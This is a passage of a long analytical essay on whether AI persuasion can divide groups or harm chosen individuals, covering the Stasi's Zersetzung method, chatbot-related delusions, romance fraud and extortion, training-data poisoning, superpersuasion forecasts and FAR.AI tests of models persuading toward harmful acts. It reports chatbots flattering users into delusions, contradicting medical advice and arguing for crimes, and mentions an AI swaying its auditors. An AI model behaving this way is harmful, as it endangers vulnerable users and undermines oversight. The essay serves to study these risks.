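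However, the growth in disagreement may be a statistical illusion caused by regression to the mean. The researchers classified commenters as liberal or conservative by their comments from June to November 2021, a period that includes the "before" months of the comparison year. Someone who happened to write a few unusually liberal comments that autumn would count as liberal, then seem to move towards the centre in winter without having changed their mind.

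The study's figures fit this explanation. In the comparison year, liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning authors both moved 0.0029 towards the centre. Around ChatGPT's launch, liberal-leaning authors moved left by 0.0001 (0.0030 − 0.0029) and conservative-leaning authors by 0.0003. Nearly all of the estimated polarization therefore comes from the year without ChatGPT. The estimate was also about four times as large among people who rarely commented. Wang and colleagues think those people used ChatGPT more, but regression to the mean would also be strongest for authors with few comments.

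The fall in hostility doesn't have this problem, but ChatGPT may not be the cause. Hostility fell about three times as much among frequent commenters, whose writing showed the least sign of AI use. The midterm election campaign had also ended three weeks before ChatGPT's launch, and the comparison year had no such campaign.

A third finding is more useful for judging the risk of discord. Replies that a detection program attributed to ChatGPT tended to side with the post they answered, whatever the replier's earlier views, and did so more than human replies did. This reinforces shared opinions among members of the same party and moderates opinions between opponents. Detection programs make mistakes, and people who wanted to agree may have asked ChatGPT for help. But a chatbot that agrees with everyone could give each side the experience of a like-minded group, even if nobody intended to divide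 them.

### Old divisions and new ones

None of these studies shows a model creating a new division. Velez and Liu attacked opinions that people already held, and the feed experiments changed how supporters of two long-established parties felt about each other. An influence operation may not need to create a new division, since most countries already have old ones it can worsen. But the effects were small, and they came from two ordinary methods, insults and a steady supply of hostile posts.

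People can easily form new divisions without a machine. In a 2019 study, Michael Macy and colleagues asked Democrats and Republicans about unfamiliar issues in separate online groups. Participants could see which party's supporters had so far been more likely to agree with each statement. Large party differences appeared, but which side each party took depended on who had answered first, so Democrats in one group could favour a position that Republicans favoured in another.

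This suggests that a swarm of AI personas could create a division without finding a perfect sentence, by making a new question look like a party matter before most people had thought about it. No published experiment seems to have tested this. The new quarrel would still divide people along existing party lines. Turning a group of friends against each other with one statement, as in Alexander's story, would be much harder, and so far it has happened only in fiction.

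## Can conversation be used to harm a chosen person?

An attacker who wants to harm one chosen person can't rely on an average effect across many people. But the attacker doesn't have to instil any particular belief, because losing friends, a job or a grip on reality harms the target whatever they believe. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, relied on this when they set out to break dissidents without arresting them.

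### The Stasi's written doctrine

The Stasi called the method *Zersetzung*, or "decomposition". *Vertiefung Methoden der Stasi*, teaching material from the agency that kept the Stasi's files (BStU), traces it to the 1950s, when officers used it to damage political organizations abroad, especially in West Berlin. A January 1976 directive made it formal doctrine. According to Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive, the aim was to splinter and paralyse opponents and isolate them from each other and the people around them. The usual targets were independent peace, environmental and human rights groups, active Christians, and people who had applied to leave the country.

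East German officers worked in secret to damage a target's reputation, career and relationships, until the person lost confidence or had too many private troubles to bother with politics. Outsiders seldom believed anyone who guessed the cause. By the 1970s the state wanted international respectability, and a dissident who had quietly given up embarrassed it less than one in prison.

All this took a lot of labour. The Stasi assigned about three officers to each target, and the historian Mike Dennis estimates that it opened cases against 4,500 to 5,000 people a year between 1985 and 1988. Under the directive, whose text is also in the Stasi-Mediathek, officers had to avoid reusing plans, keep the effort in proportion to the expected benefit, and rely mainly on experienced informers. The Stasi's manual for the method was for trained staff with a file on each target, and nobody could apply it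 mechanically.

A language model could do much of the desk work cheaply. It can read thousands of messages, summarize what matters to the person who wrote them, and draft text in any voice. It could also run the kind of swarm that Schroeder and colleagues fear. But the Stasi could call on employers, universities, housing offices and sometimes doctors, and its informers often knew the target personally. A private enemy or a foreign government has few of these advantages. AI would therefore help most where a state already controls people's jobs and homes and lacks only the staff to target more people.

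The method ruined lives, and some victims now receive special pensions. Members of the peace and human rights groups it targeted still helped bring down the government in 1989.

### How an agreeable chatbot can feed a delusion

The clearest signs that a conversation with a machine can do serious harm come from cases where nobody intended harm. Chatbot-related delusions are fixed, false beliefs that arise or grow during long chatbot conversations. Journalists often call these "AI psychosis", but psychosis, a loss of contact with reality, usually involves more than a delusion.

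Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He cut ties with his family and, on the chatbot's advice, took more of the ketamine he was already using, but he survived. Ketamine can itself distort the sense of reality, so it is hard to say how much of this the chatbot caused.

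Most explanations start with sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user and flatter them. Companies train chatbots partly on what users like, and users like agreement. Stanford's *When AI relationships trigger ‘delusional spirals’* (2026) uses transcripts from 19 people to describe the resulting loop. A user mentions a strange idea, and the chatbot treats it as an insight. The user takes this as confirmation and comes back more certain. The chatbot bases its next reply on the whole conversation, which now includes its own earlier agreement, so it is more likely to agree again. Meanwhile the user may spend less time with people who would object.

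Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why agreement can mislead even a careful reasoner:

new odds = old odds × *P*(agrees | true) / *P*(agrees | false)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 1 percent chance that their neighbours are spying on them, so the odds are 1 to 99. They ask seven friends, each with separate information and each twice as likely to agree if the suspicion is true as if it is false. If all seven agree, the odds double seven times, to 128 to 99, and the probability rises to 56 percent. If a chatbot would agree either way, its agreement is not evidence, and the probability should stay at 1 percent even if it agrees seven times. Someone who treats the chatbot's replies like the friends' opinions will conclude that the neighbours are probably spying on them.

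Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) have described the case of a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that her dead brother, a software engineer, had left behind a digital version of himself. According to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, she also believed that a chatbot could help her reach it, and the chatbot encouraged these beliefs. She had no history of psychosis, but she had gone several days with little sleep and was taking prescription stimulants, both of which can contribute to it.

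The delusion went away after treatment in hospital, but three months later she had to return briefly. By then she had stopped her antipsychotic medication and restarted the stimulants, and she was still using chatbots heavily. Her doctors know the chatbot reinforced the delusion because they could read what it had written. They can't know whether she would have become ill without it, and the relapse doesn't settle this because three possible causes were present at once.

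*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose episode it attributes to drugs. The chatbot seems to have supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. A chatbot may therefore make an illness harder to treat even when it did not cause the illness.

Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, also reviewed media reports of such cases in *The Lancet Psychiatry*. In the passage that Slashdot quotes, he concludes that chatbots may confirm or strengthen delusions and ideas of grandeur, especially in people already prone to psychosis. In many cases, chatbots had used mystical language to suggest that the user had special spiritual importance. The review can identify patterns in the reported cases, but it can't be used to estimate how common such cases are, because journalists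 report the most dramatic ones.

### How often chatbots are the cause

Medical records are a less selective source. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. According to the notes, chatbot use had worsened psychosis in 28 patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, or about one in 7,700 of all the patients whose notes were searched.

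In 18 of the 28 cases, the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms. In six, the chatbot had become the subject of the delusion. Only three patients had been healthy before they developed symptoms. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, but 25 had taken psychiatric medication at some point. The typical patient had earlier mental health problems and was becoming psychotic for the first time, which may be a particularly risky time to use a chatbot that agrees with everything.

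The true number is probably higher, because the search could find only patients whose AI use a clinician had written about. Most of the cases came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for its sycophancy. But far more people were using chatbots by then, and clinicians had begun to ask about chatbot use.

Bergson and colleagues think their figure agrees with one from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 percent of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two figures are hard to compare because one is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years and the other is a share of all users in one week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07 percent would be about 560,000 people. The World Health Organization estimates that one person in 345 has schizophrenia. If ChatGPT's users were typical,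 about 2.3 million of them would have had it before they first used the program. OpenAI's figure is therefore compatible with chatbots causing many cases or none.

People may also turn to chatbots because they are already becoming psychotic. At that stage they often sleep badly and withdraw from others, and a chatbot is available at any hour. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), which discusses whether psychiatrists should treat AI psychosis as a separate condition, notes that reported cases often look different from established chronic psychotic disorders. This is some evidence that chatbots themselves contribute to the psychosis, but a brief episode caused by drugs or lack of sleep can also look different from a chronic disorder. To settle the question, researchers would have to follow people over time and read their chat logs.

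### How newer models respond to delusional users

Researchers can test more directly whether models encourage delusions. A team from the City University of New York and King's College London invented a user called Lee, who was depressed and withdrawn and came to believe that reality was a computer simulation. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, the team tested five models at the start of the conversation, after 50 turns and after all 116. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro did badly. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did much better and became more cautious as the conversation went on.

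In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used conversations from 18 people who had reported psychological harm. They took 589 excerpts, gave each model the conversation up to a user's message, and asked it for the next reply. Another model checked the reply for 16 kinds of behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or declaring love for the user.

| Model | Replies with delusional content (%) | Replies that facilitated harm (%) |
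|---|---|---|
| Replies the users originally received | 86.2 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3 | 6.7 |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0 | 11.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6 | under 1 |

The drop from GPT-4o's 50.3 percent on a rerun to GPT-5.4's 15.6 percent is a fairer measure of progress than the 70-point drop from the original replies to GPT-5.4. The researchers chose the excerpts because the original replies were harmful, so almost any model would look better on a second try. GPT-4o had written most of those replies, and it scored 36 points lower when the researchers ran it again.

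Newer and larger models were not always better, and a model could do well on one kind of behaviour but badly on another. The small Chinese model Qwen3.5-9B rarely encouraged delusions, but it discouraged harm in only 5 percent of the relevant replies, compared with 63.2 percent for GPT-5.4. The scores are somewhat rough because the judging model's decisions matched human raters' only 78 percent of the time. Companies have since released stronger models.

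Longer conversations made several behaviours worse. When users had expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0 percent of the time, rising to 41.1 percent after the researchers added 350 earlier messages. The test with Lee seemed to show the opposite, since the two safest models grew more careful, but it used a single invented conversation. The real conversations were longer and more varied, and they contained many replies from a model that had already gone along with the user.

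Both tests measure how models behave when nobody has told them to do harm. An attacker could run an open model with different training or instructions, so GPT-5.4's low scores don't show how harmful an attacker's chatbot could be. The attacker would still have to get the target to talk to it.

### Deaths and lawsuits

Several families blame chatbots for a relative's death. The Institute for Policy Studies' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health* reports that the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life. OpenAI denied responsibility and said in court filings that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI, which runs a companion chatbot service, agreed to settle several families' suits, including one over the death of a 14-year-old in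 Florida, which leaves undecided whether the chatbots caused the harm.

The question can be hard to answer even when chat logs exist. In two violent cases, the logs show a chatbot encouraging a dangerous man, but not that it made him dangerous. HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis* describes a 56-year-old man in Connecticut who killed his mother and himself in August 2025 after ChatGPT had agreed with his belief that she was poisoning him. He had a history of alcoholism, suicidal behaviour and other mental health problems. In the other case, a 19-year-old broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot, which responded with admiration when he told it of his plan. But before he started using the chatbot, he had already tried to get jobs that would bring him close to the royal family.

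### Fraud and extortion

Criminals already use conversation to harm people, mostly for money. In romance fraud, a stranger spends weeks or months building an online relationship and then asks for money or recommends a fake investment. The FBI received 17,910 complaints about romance and similar confidence fraud in 2024, with losses of $672 million, or about $37,500 per complaint. These figures include frauds carried out without AI, and many victims never report their losses.

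Gilad Gressel and colleagues investigated how much of this work language models could take over. They interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations and found that 87 percent of the labour consisted of structured conversation, which is easy to automate. Many operations already used language models. In their small experiment, participants exchanged messages for a week with a model and a human operator, without knowing that one was a machine. Participants trusted the model more, and 46 percent complied with its request, compared with 18 percent for the human's.

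The request in that experiment was small, so nobody should expect 46 percent of people to hand over their savings. The more worrying result is that a model could keep up a friendship for a week and earn more trust than a person did. Scam compounds in Southeast Asia have trafficked thousands of people to do this work. A model can do it for almost nothing and talk to thousands of targets at once.

Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users offered Claude and other models to romance scammers as a writing aid. The same report described a hacker who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and write extortion demands tailored to each one, some for more than $500,000. This is coercion in the strict sense, because the demands relied on the threat to publish the data, which probably mattered much more than the quality of the writing.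 Models can also protect potential victims. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them.

### Could an enemy weaponize delusions?

Treyger, Matveyenko and Ayer (2025) asked in *Manipulating Minds* whether a hostile state could cause delusions on purpose. Their study for RAND, an American think tank that often advises the military, found 49 documented cases of what RAND calls AI-induced psychosis. Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat* reports that about half of the people had earlier mental health conditions. RAND says in its own summary that "most" had earlier conditions or delusions, and that a minority may have had no earlier problems. It describes the evidence as sparse and uneven, and too weak to confirm how the delusions arise or how many people have them.

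The study covers three kinds of scenario. In the first, ordinary chatbots keep reinforcing false beliefs by accident. In the second, an adversary does it deliberately, for example by tampering with a model or its training data. The third involves artificial general intelligence, a future system with broadly human abilities or better, that no longer acts as its makers intended.

Treyger and colleagues consider very large disasters, including one group attacking another under a shared delusion, as in the Rwandan genocide, but they think a modest rise in suicides and violent crime is much more likely. In the near term they expect few cases, and few among people in positions that matter to national security. Most people don't seem to be susceptible, and leading AI companies would probably notice a campaign on their own services. Beliefs are also hard to turn into actions. Chatbot-related delusions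 commonly lead to things like isolation or stopping medication, which harm the victim but are of little use to a foreign government.

They worry more about attacks on individuals or small groups, such as intelligence officers, officials or people close to them. One person with access to secrets could do great damage by acting on a belief that nobody else shares, such as that a chatbot is sentient and must be obeyed. Kiplinger adds that some military and government staff use unapproved AI tools at work, which could give an attacker a way to reach them.

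HSToday, drawing on the study, reports that someone who controlled 0.1 percent of a model's training data might be able to make it give false information. In a real test, Swedish researchers invented a disease called bixonimania, and several chatbots then described it as real. But planting a false fact in a model is very different from causing a delusion in a chosen official. Someone who believes in a disease that doesn't exist has made an ordinary mistake, which a doctor can correct.

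### From accidents to attacks

The accidental cases are frightening partly because so many people use chatbots. Suppose, for illustration, that chatbots cause a serious delusion in one user in 10,000. Among 800 million users, that would be 80,000 people. But an attacker who got one chosen person to use the same chatbot in the same way would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. To raise that to 10 percent, the attacker would have to make the chatbot 1,000 times as dangerous to that person.

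A target who was already ill or isolated would be at greater risk, and a chatbot designed to cause harm would presumably cause more than one whose makers tried to prevent it. Nobody knows how much more, because no responsible researcher would run the experiment. The accidental cases show that such harm is possible but give almost no idea of how reliably someone could cause it deliberately.

An attacker who would accept any victim in a large group has better odds. If 10,000 employees of a ministry all used a tampered chatbot, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious delusion, the chance of at least one case would be

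1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63 percent

But the attacker couldn't choose the victim, who might work in the canteen, or what the victim came to believe.

Getting enough of the target's time is another obstacle. The conversations behind the Stanford research and DelusionEval contained 391,562 messages, or roughly 20,000 for each of the 19 people, counting both sides. These people chose to talk that much, often because they found the chatbot fascinating or felt close to it. An attacker can't easily arrange this for a stranger. Slipping occasional remarks into someone's ordinary chatbot use would probably have little effect, as in the basic income experiment by Velez and colleagues.

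The proposed feedback loop also works mainly by agreement. It takes people further in a direction they have already started in, and much of the content comes from them. Someone who wants a target to sabotage a power station would also have to persuade the target to go in that direction. In experiments so far, persuasion has moved the average person by several points on questions they cared little about. An attacker who only wants the target to suffer can build on the target's existing fears, as the Stasi did when it fitted its plans to each person's weaknesses.

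Romance fraud is better evidence that a stranger can hold someone's attention for weeks and use it to do serious damage. But fraudsters don't usually start with a particular victim. They contact huge numbers of people and keep talking to the few who respond, so their success is weak evidence about the chance of trapping one named official. People who have long had access to the target are in a much stronger position. A violent partner, a relative seeking an inheritance or a cult leader doesn't need to arrange a first conversation, and knows far more about the victim than a stranger could find out.

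## How much more persuasive could stronger models become?

Today, someone who uses a chatbot to target a particular stranger is unlikely to do serious harm. Some forecasters expect this to change because they think AI will reach superpersuasion, meaning it will be clearly more persuasive than the most persuasive humans. Others doubt that words could ever have that much influence.

### Five levels of persuasive power

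People who argue about superpersuasion often have very different feats in mind, so it helps to separate them.

| Level | What the persuader can do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Below human | Explain well-supported facts convincingly, but persuade less well than a friend or a decent salesman | Models have passed this level in typed conversation |
| Ordinary human | Persuade about as well as a friend who badly wants something, or the best car salesman in town | Models beat professionals at typed chats about policy and small donations, but nobody has compared them with friends |
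| Charismatic leader | Get people to devote their lives to a cause they would otherwise have ignored | A few users have upended their lives after long chats, but nobody chose the users or the result |
| Hypnotic | Go far beyond any human leader, by winning over huge numbers of people individually or by getting them to do things they would normally refuse | None |
| Arbitrary control | Make anyone do anything their body is capable of | None |

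By the definition above, superpersuasion begins at the hypnotic level. Some people use the word for much weaker persuasion. Jack Clark (2026) used it in the title of *Import AI 462*, a newsletter about the finding that models out-persuade human experts. That use is defensible within a chat window, since the highest of Hackenburg and colleagues' 318 estimates of individual humans' persuasiveness was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the models' average. But the models' lead seems to come from volume rather than a new kind of influence.

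A persuader's level depends on how much it asks for and how many of the people it chooses agree. In the policy experiments, models modestly changed the opinions of a large share of people. Chatbot-related delusions completely changed users' lives, but only for a tiny share of users. Famous leaders also failed to move most of the people who heard them. The top two levels require large changes in most of the people the persuader picks, which no human or machine has achieved.

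### Where large gains could come from

A machine that could simulate a person accurately could try thousands of arguments on the simulation and use only the best one. Present simulations are poor, but stronger models should improve them. In the earlier formula for the gain from a search, *r* × *σ* × *E*(*k*), perfect predictions would raise the correlation *r* to 1, but the gain would be only twice as large as with a correlation of 0.5.

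The gain also depends on *σ*, how much one person's response varies from argument to argument. If *σ* is 1 point, the best of 1,000 arguments beats an average one by 3.2 points. If it is 10 points, the advantage is 32 points. Large gains are therefore possible only if some undiscovered argument would greatly change a person's views. The small benefit of personalization so far suggests that such arguments are rare, though a stronger model might invent better ones than anyone has tested.

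A model could also combine the talents of many persuaders. One person falls for a warm salesman, another for a stern preacher. Suppose each of 20 gifted persuaders could win over 5 percent of the population, and being open to one had nothing to do with being open to another. A model that could imitate all 20, and use the right one on each person, would win over

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 percent

That would be superhuman, even though people had already used every method involved. But if all 20 appeal to the same people, the figure stays at 5 percent, and people who join one cult may well be the most likely to join another. Leaders have also relied on things a model can't simply copy. Charles Manson gave his followers drugs, and Hitler had an economic crisis and a party organization. An AI system could wait for a crisis, though, or work through a human who already has a following.

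A chatbot that someone has used for years might persuade them in ways that a single conversation can't. Someone whose chatbot has given good advice about health, money and marriage for five years has a sensible reason to listen when it recommends a candidate. The basic income experiment provides a little evidence on this. Velez and colleagues report that participants' trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale in the four weeks before the hidden persuasion began. Yet in the weekly surveys that followed, the estimated effect on opinions stayed between −0.020 and 0.023 standard deviations, with no clear growth.

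Two months of passing remarks are a weak test of how persuasive a model could be to someone who has relied on it for years. But the quiz experiment with Claude suggests that trust built on good advice is also easy to lose.

An AI system could also offer money or make threats. In 2025, a writer for the prediction site Manifold promised to try hard to settle a bet as "no" and invited the site's users to talk him into "yes". Users tried arguments and threats of bad ratings. He gave in at the end, after users had pledged about $4,000 to charity and one had spent weeks pleading with him over a side bet with his own son. An AI agent with a budget could have made the same offer, but so could any human with $4,000, and users who wanted a "no" were also pressing him.

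Bribes cost money every time, while threats based on stolen secrets cost almost nothing to repeat, so AI could help more with threats than with bribes. The hacker who used Claude for extortion was already making such threats. This coercion harms victims who give in, but it doesn't show that models are becoming better at changing minds.

### Why there may be a ceiling

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that no intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he said. Caplan did change his mind about language models, which he had dismissed as hype until GPT-4 got an A on his economics exam, three months after an earlier model got a D.

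Caplan is surely right about ten words, and his objection makes arbitrary control very hard to believe in, but it has less force against persuasion over months of conversation. Earlier in the same interview, he said that a normal person can hardly follow a biased news source for a long time without absorbing its views. Rob Wiblin, who was interviewing him, agreed about the ten words but raised Holden Karnofsky's argument that machines no smarter than people could overwhelm them by numbers. Caplan replied that this didn't worry him as long as humans programmed the machines to serve human ends, but propaganda and fraud also serve human ends.

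Reading speed also limits how much a model can tell someone in a text conversation, and models already use much of the available time. In the comparison with human experts, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes and included six model replies of about 294 words each, or some 1,760 words in all. Reading them at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute takes more than seven minutes. Someone who read the whole time and never typed could take in only about twice as much.

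The experiment also gives a rough idea of what the extra words would achieve. Limiting the models to human speed and length cut their claims from about 37 per conversation to 12 and cost them 4.2 points. If the loss came from the missing claims, and persuasion keeps rising with the logarithm of their number, twice as many claims would add

4.2 × ln(2) / ln(37/12) ≈ 2.6 points

A much larger gain would have to come from better arguments or more time. Speech and video would let models convey more information, but political videos have so far been only slightly more persuasive than text.

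To make a person do anything it chose, a machine would have to know the state of their brain and be able to change it to a specific other state. Scientists can trigger seizures in rats by shining light on particular neurons, but they first have to make those neurons sensitive to light and get the light into the brain. Conversation doesn't give a machine that kind of access to neurons. Brains may also be chaotic, like the weather, so that tiny measurement errors grow quickly. If the errors doubled every minute, measuring 1,000 times as precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about ten minutes.

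Ordinary persuasion doesn't need such forecasts, because a persuader can change approach after each reply. Adjusting helps much less when the other person resists at every step.

People can also leave a conversation, and Velez and colleagues stress that a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive one. Prisoners talk to their guards every day and very rarely persuade one to let them out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, did persuade some people to release him in text-only games in which he played a captive AI, but they knew they were playing a game with a human.

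Being free to leave a conversation protects only people who want to leave, and those who developed delusions with chatbots often chose to exchange thousands of messages. Friends and relatives then become a more important protection. In Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity, people gave an obviously wrong answer about a third of the time when everyone else in the room gave it. When one other person disagreed with the group, the rate fell to between 5 and 10 percent. To keep influencing someone, a persuader would have to keep them away from people who disagree.

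### The missing training signal

Models improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer in seconds, such as mathematics and programming. Nobody can check that quickly whether a reply has changed someone's mind, and clicks are a poor measure of persuasion. Some sceptics conclude that developers have no good way to train a superhuman persuader.

A large AI company could easily afford to collect a training signal for at least short-term changes in opinion. At £12 an hour, a 20-minute session with questions before and after costs about £4 per participant, so a million conversations would cost about £4 million. The reward model in the levers study was trained on only 56,283 conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues keep most of their transcripts private, partly because anyone who had both the transcripts and the changes in opinion could use them to train persuasion models.

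Lasting changes are much harder to learn from. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, it takes about 3,000 people per strategy to measure a one-point difference between two strategies to within one point. If only a seventh of that difference remains ten months later, measuring it with the same relative precision takes 49 (7²) times as many people, or about 150,000 per strategy, and the results take ten months to arrive.

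A company could instead train a model on purchases. Sales data is plentiful and arrives quickly, and a purchase costs the buyer money, unlike moving a slider. The model would learn what makes people buy. Some of that would probably carry over to fraud, but much less to politics.

So far, progress looks gradual. In the levers study, the most persuasive combinations of methods moved people by 15.9 points. The newer models in the first two experiments against human experts averaged 13.9 points when simply told to supply facts. The comparison is rough because the studies used different issues and lengths of conversation, but it shows no leap like the one models have made in mathematics. At the levers study's rate of 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computation, a thousandfold increase would add only about 5 points.

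### Would a slight advantage be enough?

A small increase in persuasiveness may give a persuader a great deal of power. Suppose a lobbying firm wins half of its contests, and a better model raises that to 55 percent. Over 101 independent contests, its chance of winning a majority rises from 50 percent to about 84 percent.

A slight advantage can also matter when only a few people decide. For example, if each member of a nine-person board is equally likely to vote for or against a merger, it has a 50 percent chance of passing. If private conversations raise each member's chance of voting yes to 55 percent, the merger's chance of passing rises to 62 percent.

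Both examples assume that no one pushes back, and rivals with the same models would cancel much of the gain. But equal access wouldn't remove every advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the models could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. They also worry that an AI system with aims of its own could sway the people who audit it. The leaders of AI companies are probably especially exposed to this, because they rely on their own models every day and have good reason to want to trust them.

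Being well informed only partly protects people. The models' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points with people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 with people who knew more. But powerful people also have advisers and rivals who notice when someone gains influence over them. Grigori Rasputin was murdered by a group of nobles and politicians in 1916, after he had won the trust of Russia's last tsar and tsarina, who believed he could heal their sick son.

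A slight advantage therefore most helps someone who takes part in many contests and can tolerate losing some of them. It helps much less if an attacker wants to ruin one particular person, because raising the chance of success from 1 percent to 2 percent still leaves a 98 percent chance of failure.

### Forecasts and how they turned out

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, from August 2021, contains some of the earliest forecasts specific enough to check. It predicts that the first major use of AI persuasion will be to reduce vaccine hesitancy in 2022, and that political campaigns will then use it heavily before the election of Kamala Harris (quoted in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*). Harris lost in 2024, and no major vaccine campaign of this kind seems to have taken place in 2022. *Introducing AI 2027* otherwise praises the essay highly, but counts its predicted rise in AI propaganda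 as a miss. By 2024, though, models could already shift voters' opinions in experiments, so Kokotajlo was more wrong about how soon people would use this ability than about whether models would have it.

On 25 October 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" well before it surpassed people in general intelligence (University of Birmingham, *Super-persuasive AI*). He gave no date and didn't define superhuman persuasion or general intelligence. If being more persuasive than human experts in a typed chat counts as superhuman, he was right about the order, because models had done that by June 2026 and still weren't better than people at everything. "Well before" looks doubtful, since by then models were also producing new mathematical proofs, a sign of progress in general intelligence. If he meant the hypnotic level of persuasion, we can't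 yet tell whether he was right.

Two years later, Altman worried about persuasion that nobody intends. According to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), this troubled him more than a deliberate takeover by AI. A worry can't be scored as a forecast, but the cases of chatbot-related delusions make this one reasonable.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more sceptical prediction in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025: that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that events are already proving them wrong. It cites suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots, and GPT-4's success in one-on-one debates.

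Neither example settles the matter. The participants in the debate had nothing to lose by changing their minds, and nobody can compare the chatbots in the suicide cases with trained humans who tried to do the same. The experiment with Save the Children comes closer, because giving cost the participants money. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests of this kind because people often give to charity of their own accord. Their forecast also remains unresolved.

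### What would change the estimate

On present evidence, stronger models will most likely shift opinions by a few more points per conversation and strongly influence a minority of people who rely on a chatbot for years. Hypnotic persuasion is possible, but there is no evidence for it, and there is no good reason to expect arbitrary control over people.

Tests that require a real sacrifice from participants would be the most informative. Researchers could run them ethically by asking people to do things that are good for them, such as quitting smoking, which a breath test can check. If a model got three times as many smokers to quit as trained counsellors did, and most of them were still not smoking a year later, much larger gains in persuasiveness would look likely.

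The estimate would also rise if a model beat expert humans while limited to their speed and length, because it could only win by choosing better words. It would rise too if a simulation reliably picked the right argument for a particular person, or if the effects of repeated conversations added up instead of fading.

The estimate should fall if several more generations of models shift people's views by about the same amount, or if people learn to discount arguments from machines. There is little sign so far that people are learning to do this. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

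## Do existing safeguards address the danger?

An attempt to persuade or harm someone with a chatbot can fail at several points. The model may refuse to help, the company that runs it may close the operator's account, or a regulator may fine the operator. A platform may take the messages down, or the target may see through them. These safeguards work best against open incitement and outright deception, but the method that has changed opinions most in experiments is to present a long list of mostly accurate facts, which usually breaks no rule.

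Three cases are especially hard to address. A lobby group's chatbot may tell voters only true things, all of which favour one side. A fraudster may use an openly available model, which anyone can download and run on a private machine. A user may invite the persuasion, for instance by repeatedly asking a chatbot to confirm a wild theory.

### Refusals by the model

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, has tested whether models will try to persuade people of harmful things. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) told each model to convince a user of a statement. The 600 statements ranged from "Cake is better than pie" to calls for kidnapping and mass murder. GPT-4o played the user, who strongly disagreed at first, with a belief between 0 and 20 on a 100-point scale. After each of three rounds, another copy of GPT-4o judged whether the model's message was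 an attempt to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeded.

The researchers measured willingness to persuade rather than success because trying to talk real people into terrorism would be unethical, and simulated people are a poor guide to how real ones respond. Success can also be hard to detect, since a message that fails with one reader may work on another. If a recruiter's chatbot wrote to a million people and persuaded one in 100,000, an ordinary experiment would find no effect, but the recruiter would have ten new members. However, the test doesn't measure how skilled a persuader is.

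In 2025, many models would argue for crimes they refused to help with directly. GPT-4o tried to persuade the user in 59 of 100 clearly harmful cases, but refused every request for help with the same acts. Its developers had apparently trained it to recognize requests for help with a crime, but not requests to talk someone else into one.

The judge model was reasonably reliable, matching the majority view of three human raters 84 percent of the time, though only 77 percent on the clearly harmful subjects. When other models acted as the judge or user, GPT-4o's rate of attempts on those subjects ranged from 56 to 74 percent.

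The latest results, from February 2026, are mixed. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the clearly harmful statements. Gemini 3 Pro did so about 90 percent of the time on its low reasoning setting and about 25 percent on its high one. An earlier Google model had improved. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) reported that, after FAR.AI shared its first results with Google, a new version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme statements. That improvement did not carry over to the next generation. All three companies have since released newer models, and a good score for one model is weak evidence about its successor.

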